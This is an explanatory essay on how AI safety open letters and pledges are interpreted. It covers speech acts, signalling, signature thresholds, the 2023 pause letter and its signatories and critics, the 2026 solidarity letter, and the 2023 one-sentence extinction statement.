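# How AI safety pledges and open letters are read by specialists, the press and the people who sign them

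## What a pledge or an open letter does, and how readers can differ about it

An open letter is a public text signed by people who endorse it. It is usually addressed nominally to a recipient such as a company or a government, but its drafters write for everyone else who will see it. A pledge is a public statement by a company or a person about what they themselves will do. Both have become common in the argument over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Researchers and members of the public have signed letters about the risks, employees have signed letters to their own employers, and the companies have published safety pledges.

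Readers bring different knowledge and purposes to these texts. Drafters remember which phrases they argued over. Specialists, meaning people who work on AI, AI safety or AI policy, know the earlier letters and the disputes behind particular words. A journalist may have an afternoon to turn a page of text and a thousand names into a headline, and a lay reader may see only that headline. Company managers and officials often read to find out whether they are being asked to do something. Some of the resulting disagreements are about what the words mean, but readers who agree on the meaning can still disagree about what the signatories did by signing.

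### Asserting, asking and promising

The philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to this gap in the mid-twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates his point with the sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future." A listener can understand the sentence perfectly and still not know whether the speaker is predicting, ordering or threatening. Austin called this further element the force of the words. Philosophers distinguish force from content, since the same content can have different forces.

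Assertions, requests and promises are the forces that matter most for letters and pledges. An old example about shopping shows how they differ. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows him and lists whatever he puts in the trolley. At the till the two lists match. But if the trolley had held the wrong things, the detective would have had to correct his list, while the husband would have had to change his shopping. An assertion is like the detective's list, because it has to match the world. Requests and promises are like the husband's list, because somebody has to make the world match the words. With a promise, that person is the speaker, so people can promise only future acts within their control.

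Here are three invented sentences about AI safety:

- "Advanced AI could escape human control."
- "AI companies should let outsiders test their models before release."
- "We will not release a model that fails our safety tests."

On their face these are an assertion, a request and a promise, but how each one functions can depend on the speaker and the setting. If a group of scientists sends a minister the sentence about AI escaping human control, the minister will probably take it as a request to act, much as a passenger who hears "You're standing on my foot" understands that he should move. Philosophers call this an indirect speech act. It depends on what the speaker intends and on whether the audience can tell, and a hundred signatories may not all intend the same thing.

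The sentence about outside testing is a plain request when a professor signs it. When the head of an AI company signs it, it also applies to her own company, so a reader could fairly conclude that she has promised to let the testers in. She may reply that she wanted a rule for everybody and promised nothing. The sentence about failed safety tests is a promise if the company publishes it, but it is closer to a prediction if one of the company's engineers says it in an interview, since the engineer does not decide what the company releases.

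Confusing assertions, requests and promises has consequences because each goes wrong in a different way. Critics can ask people who assert something how they know it. If a company turns down a request, the people who asked have not failed at anything. A company that ignores its own promise has broken it, and an insincere promise is still a promise (Austin called it an "abuse"). The recipient of a promise can release the person who made it, though it is hard to say who the recipient of a public pledge is.

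### What a signature can mean

Most people who sign an open letter did not write it, and the printed list of names doesn't show why each person signed. Some may agree with every line. Others may agree on balance, want to draw attention to the subject, support the organisers, or want to stand with colleagues who have already signed.

Some academics hold themselves to the strict reading of a signature. Keith Whittington wrote in *Academics and Open Letters* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2020) that anyone who signs a thirteen-point plan has to take responsibility for all thirteen points. Grimmelmann, in *A Statement on Signing* (2024), treats a signature as a commitment to endorse the text and defend it in detail if challenged. He adds that colleagues hold different and entirely reasonable views of what signing means, and the evidence from AI supports him.

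In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, wrote to 143 of its early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke with 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Benjamin Rosman said that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe." Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line." One anonymous signatory had not read it all. Several mainly wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. The paper was written for a university course and had a small, self-selected sample, so it can't show how many of the letter's signatories felt this way. It does show that the strict reading was wrong about some of them, including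 well-known experts whose names gave the letter its authority.

Support for the organisers is harder to observe, since few people would give it as their reason for signing. There are hints of it in law, where professors often sign amicus briefs, in which outsiders advise a court. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy complained in *Richard Fallon on Law Professor Amicus Briefs* (2011) that some professors do not even skim the briefs that carry their names. Someone who signs a document without reading it presumably trusts whoever sent it round.

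Solidarity is easier to find, because organisers sometimes ask for it openly. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter backing Anthropic, a competitor of both companies, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* quotes the letter's stated purpose, "to create shared understanding and solidarity".

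People also disagree about whether a long list of names should persuade a reader. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks philosophers should not sign petitions, because a petition persuades partly through the number and respectability of its signatories, and she considers belief on that basis "always intellectually uninquisitive". The Faculty Lounge's *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (2019) sets out her view and replies with the example of climate change. A joint letter from many prominent climate scientists would help the public more than the best-argued paper by one of them, because the consensus is itself an important fact. That reply seems right when the signatories are experts writing within their field, but it is much weaker for a letter that mixes experts with thousands of other people. Whittington distinguishes between a citizen who signs a petition, who adds one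 to a count, and an academic who signs with a title, who lends expert judgement. It would be a mistake to read the number of signatures on a mixed letter as a count of expert opinions, because it measures how many people care enough to sign.

### What a signature costs

Signing an open letter online takes a minute, and a company can publish a pledge for almost nothing. Economists call talk cheap when it does not directly affect anyone's payoffs. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such talk can sometimes be credible, although some conclude that nobody should believe it.

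Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco, a firm, does not know but must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job, which would only exhaust her, and 1 from the undemanding one. Sally then has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. But if a low-ability Sally also got 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody can check her work, she would claim high ability whatever the truth was, and Rayco would learn nothing from her claim.

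A company's announcement that it takes safety seriously is much like this altered case. Careful and careless companies would both make it, since both want customers and regulators to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also describe an intermediate case, in which a speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. She can still be believed if she speaks in broad categories, because the smallest possible lie would then be to claim the next category, which would put her in a job she cannot handle. So vagueness in a pledge is not always a sign of bad faith.

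A speaker whose words alone would not be believed can send a costly signal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI and defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they back down or fail to follow through. Public commitments can qualify, on the theory that they make it harder for the sender to back out. But the sender suffers that harm only if somebody notices the broken commitment and cares about it.

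For an employee the price may come at once. Take two people who agree with a letter criticising their employer. One feels strongly, so that signing is worth 10 to her in whatever units she likes. To her colleague, who agrees mildly, it is worth 2. If signing costs nothing, both sign and no reader can tell them apart. If signing brings a risk of dismissal that each of them weighs at 5, only she signs. A reader who knows about the risk can infer strong conviction from her name, and could not have inferred it from a free signature. (Whether she is right about the danger is another matter. People take risks for mistaken beliefs too.)

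In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 500 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They also wrote that Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The offer made the threat easier to carry out and therefore more believable, but it also made the threat weaker evidence of how strongly each person felt. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) cites a person with direct knowledge of the talks who said the board was ready to find out whether the staff would really leave.

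Signatories of the 2026 letter in support of Anthropic risked less. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, all from verified current employees, about half of whom withheld their names. Altman had also told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, so the OpenAI signatories were hardly defying him. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lost at least one employee over the controversy. The departure of Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, is better evidence of conviction than any single anonymous signature.

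### Knowing where the others stand

Suppose every student in a classroom knows that the instructor, Peter, will be late, but each thinks that nobody else knows. Philosophers call this mutual knowledge. If one student then says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again," nobody learns anything new about Peter, but everyone now knows that everyone knows, and knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses this example to show how a public announcement turns mutual knowledge into common knowledge.

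An open letter can do the same for an opinion that people hold privately, and the organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" gave this reason for writing one. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their argument that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies through fear that a rival would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

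What others do matters because people run less risk in a crowd. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. For example, five employees might be deciding whether to sign a letter. Ana will sign even if nobody else has, Ben once one other person has, Carla once two have, Dev once three have and Emil once four have. Ana signs, so Ben does too, then Carla, and so on until all five have signed.

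If Ben is slightly more cautious and waits for two signatures instead of one, Ana signs and nobody follows. Ben and Carla are each waiting for a second signature, Dev for a third and Emil for a fourth. The average threshold rises only from 2 to 2.2, but the letter gets one signature instead of five.

Granovetter stated the rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t and F gives the share whose thresholds are no higher than r(t). The process stops when a step adds nobody. In his own example, a hundred people with thresholds from 0 to 99 stand in a square, and all of them join a riot. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, one person breaks a window and the rest look on. He suggested that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost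 identical.

A short list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that everyone else disagrees. The Google and OpenAI letter had more than 160 signatories from Google when Axios reported on it, and Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people. Some of the others may have disagreed, some may have been waiting for more people to sign, and many had perhaps not heard of the letter. By 10 March, Fortune put the total across both companies at nearly 900. That growth could mean that people signed once enough others had, but it would look much the same if they had signed as the news reached them.

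Organisers can influence the chain of signatures. The Future of Life Institute collected signatures from hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the pause letter, so people who would sign only if many others had could see that many already had. Some people say outright that they will sign only if enough others do.

### Wording that leaves things open

Drafters can also gather names through deliberate ambiguity, which is wording they leave open so that people with different views can endorse it. An invented example is "Companies should develop advanced AI only with great caution." Someone who wants companies to stop training larger models can sign that sentence, and so can someone who wants one more round of tests before each release.

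The argument for such wording is that it helps people form coalitions. People who want action for different reasons seldom agree on a detailed text, and if each insists on their own version, there will be no letter. The signatories who spoke with Struckman and Kupiec worried about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and much else, but all of them thought that AI development was moving too fast. People in that position can truthfully sign a joint statement of the view they share. A government may also learn from the group's breadth that people who disagree about the remedy agree that there is a problem.

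A letter loses content as its coalition of signers grows. Blackman (2016), in *Scholars' Letters*, remarked that if 1,100 law professors really all agreed with every sentence of their letter, it must be too bland to add much. Richard Fallon, a Harvard law professor quoted in ABA Journal's *Harvard Law Prof Says Many Scholars' Amicus Briefs Are Not Very Scholarly*, made a similar complaint about briefs that drafters reduce to "the lowest common denominator" to win many signatures.

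A more serious objection is that open wording misleads readers about what people agreed to. Suppose 1,000 people sign the sentence about great caution, and 300 of them want a halt while 700 want more tests. A newspaper reports that a thousand people have called for a halt. A company replies that a thousand people have endorsed the kind of testing it already does. Both can quote the text accurately. Whittington, on The Volokh Conspiracy, put much of the blame on the signatories, arguing that anyone who lets others falsely claim their support is "fostering a lie".

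Defenders of open wording can answer that experienced readers know how these texts come about and discount them accordingly. That may be true of specialists. In *Observations and a hypothesis on the Harper's letter* (2020), a blogger asked how much of an open letter's meaning lies in its literal wording and how much depends on who else signs it, where it appears and what it glosses over. Readers need background knowledge to use these clues. Lay readers who see only the headline lack it, so the defence is weakest for them, and they are the largest audience.

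Vague wording does more damage in a promise than in a call for attention. If signatories only want to draw attention to a subject, a reader who overestimates how much they agree may still get the main point. But a company that makes a vague promise can decide afterwards what counts as keeping it. If it pledged "great caution", it could release almost any model and maintain that it had been very cautious.

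## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) went online on 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, though it is dated 22 March. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

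"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also proposed how to use the six months. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would turn to making existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust. Developers would also work with policymakers on many measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes.

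Much of the later dispute was about things the signatories had not asked for. One sentence in the letter reads "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published three days later, repeats the point: research could continue, companies could keep selling systems already on the market, and the request concerned "a very small pool of actors", which did not include university groups training small models.

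However, the drafters left important matters open. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered in its FAQ that training computation was a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gave no figure. The signatories also called for a pause of "at least" six months without saying what would end it. Readers who expected good protocols within months could see this as a short break, while those who doubted that anybody could show such a system to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt could see it as an indefinite stop.

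The letter was mainly a request, and signing it bound nobody. Signatories who ran AI companies were, in principle, also asking themselves to pause. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, signed and afterwards tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was "the best idea", according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Some people at Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed too. When Vice reported on the letter, nobody from OpenAI, the company that built GPT-4, had signed.

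The drafters supported the request with claims about where AI was heading, and they phrased the dangers as questions. They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. A reader could share the worry about propaganda and find the one about nonhuman minds absurd. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in the footnotes.

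### How the names got there

The institute's staff wrote the letter. According to the FAQ, they consulted AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, and the heads of several non-profit organisations. Everybody else learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. Nearly all the signatories were therefore offered a finished text to sign or decline.

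The institute had asked recipients to keep the letter private until a set date, but somebody shared it on social media early. Impostors then signed it as Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. Altman's fake signature was particularly misleading because it made the head of OpenAI appear to be asking his own company to pause.

*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Gorrell that staff had removed false signatures of Altman and Bill Gates and tightened their vetting as soon as they learned of them. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared too. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they were shocked by some of the names and "didn't trust any of it".

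The Future of Life Institute then stopped displaying new signatures but kept collecting them. In a notice, it cited high demand and said its staff had directly verified the names near the top. It now checks every signature on its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review each signature. It marks some names as "verified", meaning that staff have been in direct contact with the person or have found a public declaration online that the person had signed the letter.

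Published signature totals varied widely. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and Reuters more than 1,800 two days later, while Vice put the number above 30,000. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the letter from 5 May gives 27,565. Struckman and Kupiec, writing that spring, put it at over 50,000. In August 2026 the institute was still accepting signatures and displayed 31,810. Some of the higher figures probably include names that staff had not yet checked.

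### What the early signatories wanted

A verified signature doesn't show why the person signed. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, tried to find out in the weeks after publication. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because they expected a message from an MIT account to reach that second group. They asked for half an hour and offered online forms to people who had less time, so only 21 of the 37 contributors gave interviews. The interviewees came from five continents and ranged from retired academics to chief executives. All of them approved how the paper presented them.

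The students acknowledge that their sample leaves out everyone who declined to sign. It also leaves out nearly all of the tens of thousands who signed later through the web form, and people with mixed feelings may have been more eager to explain their views than people who simply agreed.

Few of the respondents had expected a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect a six-month pause". Some did want one, including Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience and thought it would be particularly wise to step back and let everyone breathe. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, signed even though he disagreed with both the request and the reasons given for it. Vardi also signed, despite objecting to nearly all of the text.

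Signatories hoped to reach developers, regulators and the public. Many sympathised with the developers, seeing them as trapped by competition. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, considered a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. Reiner thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since a manager who wanted to slow down could now point to a thousand experts. Perilli was doubtful, because he thought nobody with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver human-level AI would let some researchers or ethicists get in the way.

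Others were thinking about regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was pleased at how fast the US government was moving. He expected that it would "probably mess it up", but he preferred that to neglect.

Several respondents cared most about reaching the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates thought it could have an effect because of its main signatories. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with the attention even if the moratorium failed.

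The signatories wanted to draw public attention to very different problems. Vardi told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us" and talked about economic polarisation and phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman worried about fraudsters who clone a voice and stage a false kidnapping, Isola about weapons, and Winfield about the low pay and psychological harm experienced by people who moderate online content. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about the survival of humanity, and he thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, but the list of signatures did not show how Perilli's view differed from Koppel's.

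MIT News quotes Will Knight's summary in Wired: "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity." This fairly describes the people who answered the students.

### "Elon Musk's AI letter"

Press reports gave readers little sign of this variety, and many began with Elon Musk. Fortune opened its report with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and The Star called the letter Musk's in its headline, *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023). Musk comes fourth on the institute's own list of prominent signatories, after Bengio, Russell and Bart Selman, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had not helped draft the letter.

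Journalists had reasons to put Musk first. He was by far the most famous signatory, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Some critics suspected that he wanted to slow a competitor, a suggestion Tegmark called "quite hilarious". But his name changed what people thought the letter was about. A lay reader who learned only that Musk wanted AI stopped would have had little reason to think about Winfield's content moderators.

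The request also became broader as people repeated it. Reuters' opening sentence described a demand for a pause "in research", although the next paragraph gave the limit correctly. In a later essay on the Israeli site Utopia, a writer who had considered signing said that tens of thousands of scientists and technologists had called for a halt to all research advancing AI "in any form". Computing put the supposed motive in its headline, *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*.

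The doom reading has good support in the letter's text. The drafters had asked about minds that might replace us, and the institute exists partly to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. A reporter who picked out those lines was reporting what the signatories had put their names to. The reading was wrong about what most of the signatories in the students' sample feared, but nobody could have learned that from the letter.

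The organisers raised several concerns. Vice reported that at a press conference the day after publication, Bengio spoke about concentrated power and the threat to democracy. Tegmark said the worst case was that humans would gradually lose control of civilisation, but that the current danger was losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies".

Musk had much in common with the students' respondents. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, reported him saying that he had wanted to state "for the record" that he thought there should be a pause. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had similarly said in March that the organisers probably meant the letter "as a conversation starter". Pichai ran one of the companies that the signatories were asking to pause, and if he could treat the request as an invitation to talk, he did not have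 to refuse it.

### The researchers in the footnotes

The letter's main text opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists twelve works, the first of which is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Margaret Mitchell wrote it with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and all four objected to the letter.

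Bender objected that the letter misrepresented their paper, which had warned against the rush towards ever larger models. In a tweet quoted by Vice, she wrote that the harms it described "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". She said they came from companies using existing systems in ways that concentrated power, reproduced oppression and polluted the supply of information. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher the letter cited, had argued that present-day AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so.

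Tegmark replied that citing somebody "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", and not the whole letter. The rule is reasonable and most scholars would accept it, but the citation of *Stochastic Parrots* breaks it. Its authors did not endorse the sentence, because they rejected the idea of human-competitive intelligence on which it depends. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was also cited in the footnote and stood by the letter, so the citation was fair to at least one of the researchers. A lay reader could not have told the supporters from the opponents in that list, and might have taken all twelve works as further endorsements of the letter.

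Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, trust what it produces, and blame the machine for harms when they should blame the company that built it.

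They also objected to another footnote, which lists eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society has paused. They pointed out that eugenics has done real harm since the nineteenth century. The wording was a minor slip, but it fitted their view that the institute cared more about imagined harms than actual ones.

Several other specialists thought the letter would help the companies it was supposed to restrain, since a warning from a thousand experts that a product may soon outsmart humanity also advertises the product. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said that companies were already overhyping their products and that talk of long-term risks distracted from enforcing the law now. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor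 and Arvind Narayanan accepted that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were risks, but "not in the way the letter implies." Narayanan also feared that exaggerated claims would lead companies to lock their models away from outside researchers, making the risks harder to study.

The institute answered in its FAQ that AI systems were already starting to compete with people at many tasks and that it saw no natural barrier to further progress, though it said it might be wrong. Models far more capable than GPT-4 followed within a few years, so the drafters' expectation of rapid progress has held up better than the charge that they were exaggerating. The complaint about present harms does not depend on that forecast. A carelessly built or cheap system can do damage even if it isn't powerful, and the proposed pause would have left GPT-4 on sale.

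### The organisers' replies

"I think there's a lot of misunderstanding about the letter," Russell says in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*. He explained that the letter meant powerful technology had arrived without rules to go with it, and governments needed time to catch up. Some people had believed it would ban AI research.

He was right about the supposed ban, but his summary does not quite match the letter either. He spoke of pausing the development and release of more powerful models, while the signatories had asked laboratories to pause training. He also described regulation as the purpose of the pause, as Bengio did at the press conference. Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and experts would use the six months to write safety protocols while work on regulation went on "in parallel". In its FAQ, the institute said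 its "central hope" was that the companies would coordinate with one another. These accounts differ in emphasis, and the aims they describe could all be part of one plan. Still, readers could understandably be unsure of the main point when the experts whom the drafters had consulted stressed a different part of the plan.

Another weakness of clarifying the letter after publication is that the institute had the authority to explain only what its own staff meant, not what signatories such as Vardi meant. The signatories had agreed only to the letter, and the institute's FAQ carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect their views.

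### Signing what one only partly believes

The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Vardi and mentions his membership of the US national academies of science and engineering. He did not accept most of the text, though a reader of the list would naturally conclude that he did. Gebru and colleagues, who knew the field well, drew a similar conclusion about other signatories. They were "dismayed to see the number of computing professionals who have signed", and took the signatures as support for a view that, on the students' evidence, many of those professionals may not have held.

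So there is a good case that these signatures misled people, but it is weaker than it looks for signatories like Perilli, who only thought the request would fail. A trade union can ask for a ten per cent rise while expecting four, and nobody accuses it of lying. Asking sincerely requires wanting the thing, or at least thinking it would be good. Signatories' doubts that a pause would happen were the students' most striking finding, but they are not evidence of insincerity. Baeza-Yates is a harder case, because he thought the request itself was wrong.

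Rosman defended signing by saying that a signatory weighs up the text and signs if it is right on average. Koppel said the aim was to get as many people as possible to agree on some common ground. Both also had practical grounds for signing, since they had no chance to edit the text and not signing would also have sent a message.

Suppose opinions on slowing AI run from 0, for no slowing at all, to 10, for a permanent ban, and the letter's position is 7. If a professor whose own view is 5 signs it, readers will think her view is 7. If she stays silent, they may think it is 2. Signing is therefore less misleading, because readers would be wrong about her view by two points instead of three.

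This works when only one professor does it. If a hundred people at 5 all reason as she does, newspapers will report that a hundred experts are at 7 when they are all at 5. Some errors go the other way, since readers would also place Koppel at 7 when he was near 10, but the errors may not cancel out. On the danger of catastrophe, they seem to have gone mostly in one direction, because a large majority of the students' respondents did not share the apocalyptic scenario found in parts of the text.

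Signatories could reduce the damage by stating their reservations in public. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Reuters that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right", and Mostaque tweeted his doubts. Bengio published a long explanation. Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes him as saying that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. These remarks helped readers understand what the signatures meant. But the list gave only names, titles and affiliations, and journalists did not ask most signatories for their views.

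The institute wrote in its FAQ, "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK." That seems right for signatories who wanted to slow the most advanced work and disagreed about the reasons or the length of the pause, but it is much less convincing for anyone who thought the central request was mistaken and did not say so. Attracting attention was a worthwhile aim, but the letter did so because readers believed that eminent scientists wanted what it asked for.

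### No laboratory paused

The companies kept working on more powerful models during the six months. In September, Tegmark told the Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them. He said that many corporate leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause, but that "no company can pause alone".

Critics of the idea had given similar reasons. Pichai called it a collective action problem. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China if it did not happen in the United States. The institute had replied in its FAQ that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. On the same page, it conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Tegmark told The Guardian that the pause should last until models could meet agreed safety standards.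 A longer pause would weaken the institute's reply about China, since others would have more time to catch up.

Tegmark nonetheless counted the letter a success. He said it had made worry about AI "socially acceptable", and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the AI safety summit that the British government was planning for November. As the letter's organiser, he had an interest in seeing it that way. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also alarming politicians, and nobody can say how much of the change was due to the letter. Most of the students' respondents had wanted the issue to get more attention, and it did.

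Specialists have since misdescribed the request too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a research paper on how to evaluate AI systems, uses "the Pause letters" for both the letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May 2023. It describes them as calls for a pause in "AI research", the misreading that Russell had tried to correct three years earlier.

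## The 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who are Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei respectively. None of these three executives had signed the pause letter.

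### One sentence and a chosen list

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told Canada's parliament that he had initiated the statement. He said that for most of his time in the field, researchers had treated human extinction as a taboo subject and feared for their careers if they raised it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave Roose a similar reason for the statement. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many others were worried in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes the preamble as more than twice as long as the statement. In it, the organisers wrote that they wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

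The organizers' main aim, then, was to report an opinion, so they needed a text that people with quite different views could sign. Hendrycks said they had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list "dilutes the message". The new statement included no remedy or timetable, whereas anyone who signed the pause letter had to accept both or overlook them.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #14*, quotes a reader, George McGowan, who thought the organisers had published the strongest sentence that all the important people would accept, so its strength depended on whichever of them was least worried. Suppose the organisers want signatures from five famous scientists, who put the chance of extinction at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. All five can sign a sentence that would be true even if the chance were only 1 per cent. A reader then learns what the least worried scientist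 will accept and very little about the other four.

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. They also chose which names to print, because they thought the statement would carry more authority if everyone listed met a certain standard. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, signed, but they left him off the list.

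The printed list, which is not alphabetical, starts with Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Each person has one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Amodei has the first label, while Altman, Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben have the second. The labels help lay readers see who is speaking as an expert. The press release is less helpful, since it highlights three Turing Award winners without mentioning that one of them, Martin Hellman, won for cryptography.

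A list of selected signatories is better evidence of expert opinion than a list open to everybody, but it can't show what share of experts agreed, because nobody published the number who declined. The press release did say that Meta's leaders had not signed. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, titled his response to the statement "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!" and said in it that he really respected some of the people who had signed (Ng, 2023).

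### What a signatory had to believe

A person can sign a statement about "mitigating" the risk of extinction without thinking the risk is large. The economist Garett Jones, whom Mowshowitz quotes, admired the care behind the word and pointed out that halving a small risk counts as mitigating it. A signatory does have to think there is some chance that AI will lead to extinction, since nobody can reduce a risk of zero, but she can think the chance is one in a thousand.

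The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) called the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" ambiguous, but took it to imply an autonomous AI system that goes rogue. Someone who mainly fears that terrorists will design a virus with a chatbot's help could also sign the statement.

The phrase "should be a global priority" makes the sentence a claim about what ought to happen, and in practice a request, but the signatories did not say who should act or how. Lazar and his co-authors held that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems humanity faces, and they doubted that extinction from AI was one. The indefinite article in "a global priority" favours a looser reading, in which a priority is anything that deserves a place on the list. *Mitigating the risk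 of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, January 2026) expresses the same idea with a much stronger adjective, "overriding". Many of the 2023 signatories would probably have refused to sign that version.

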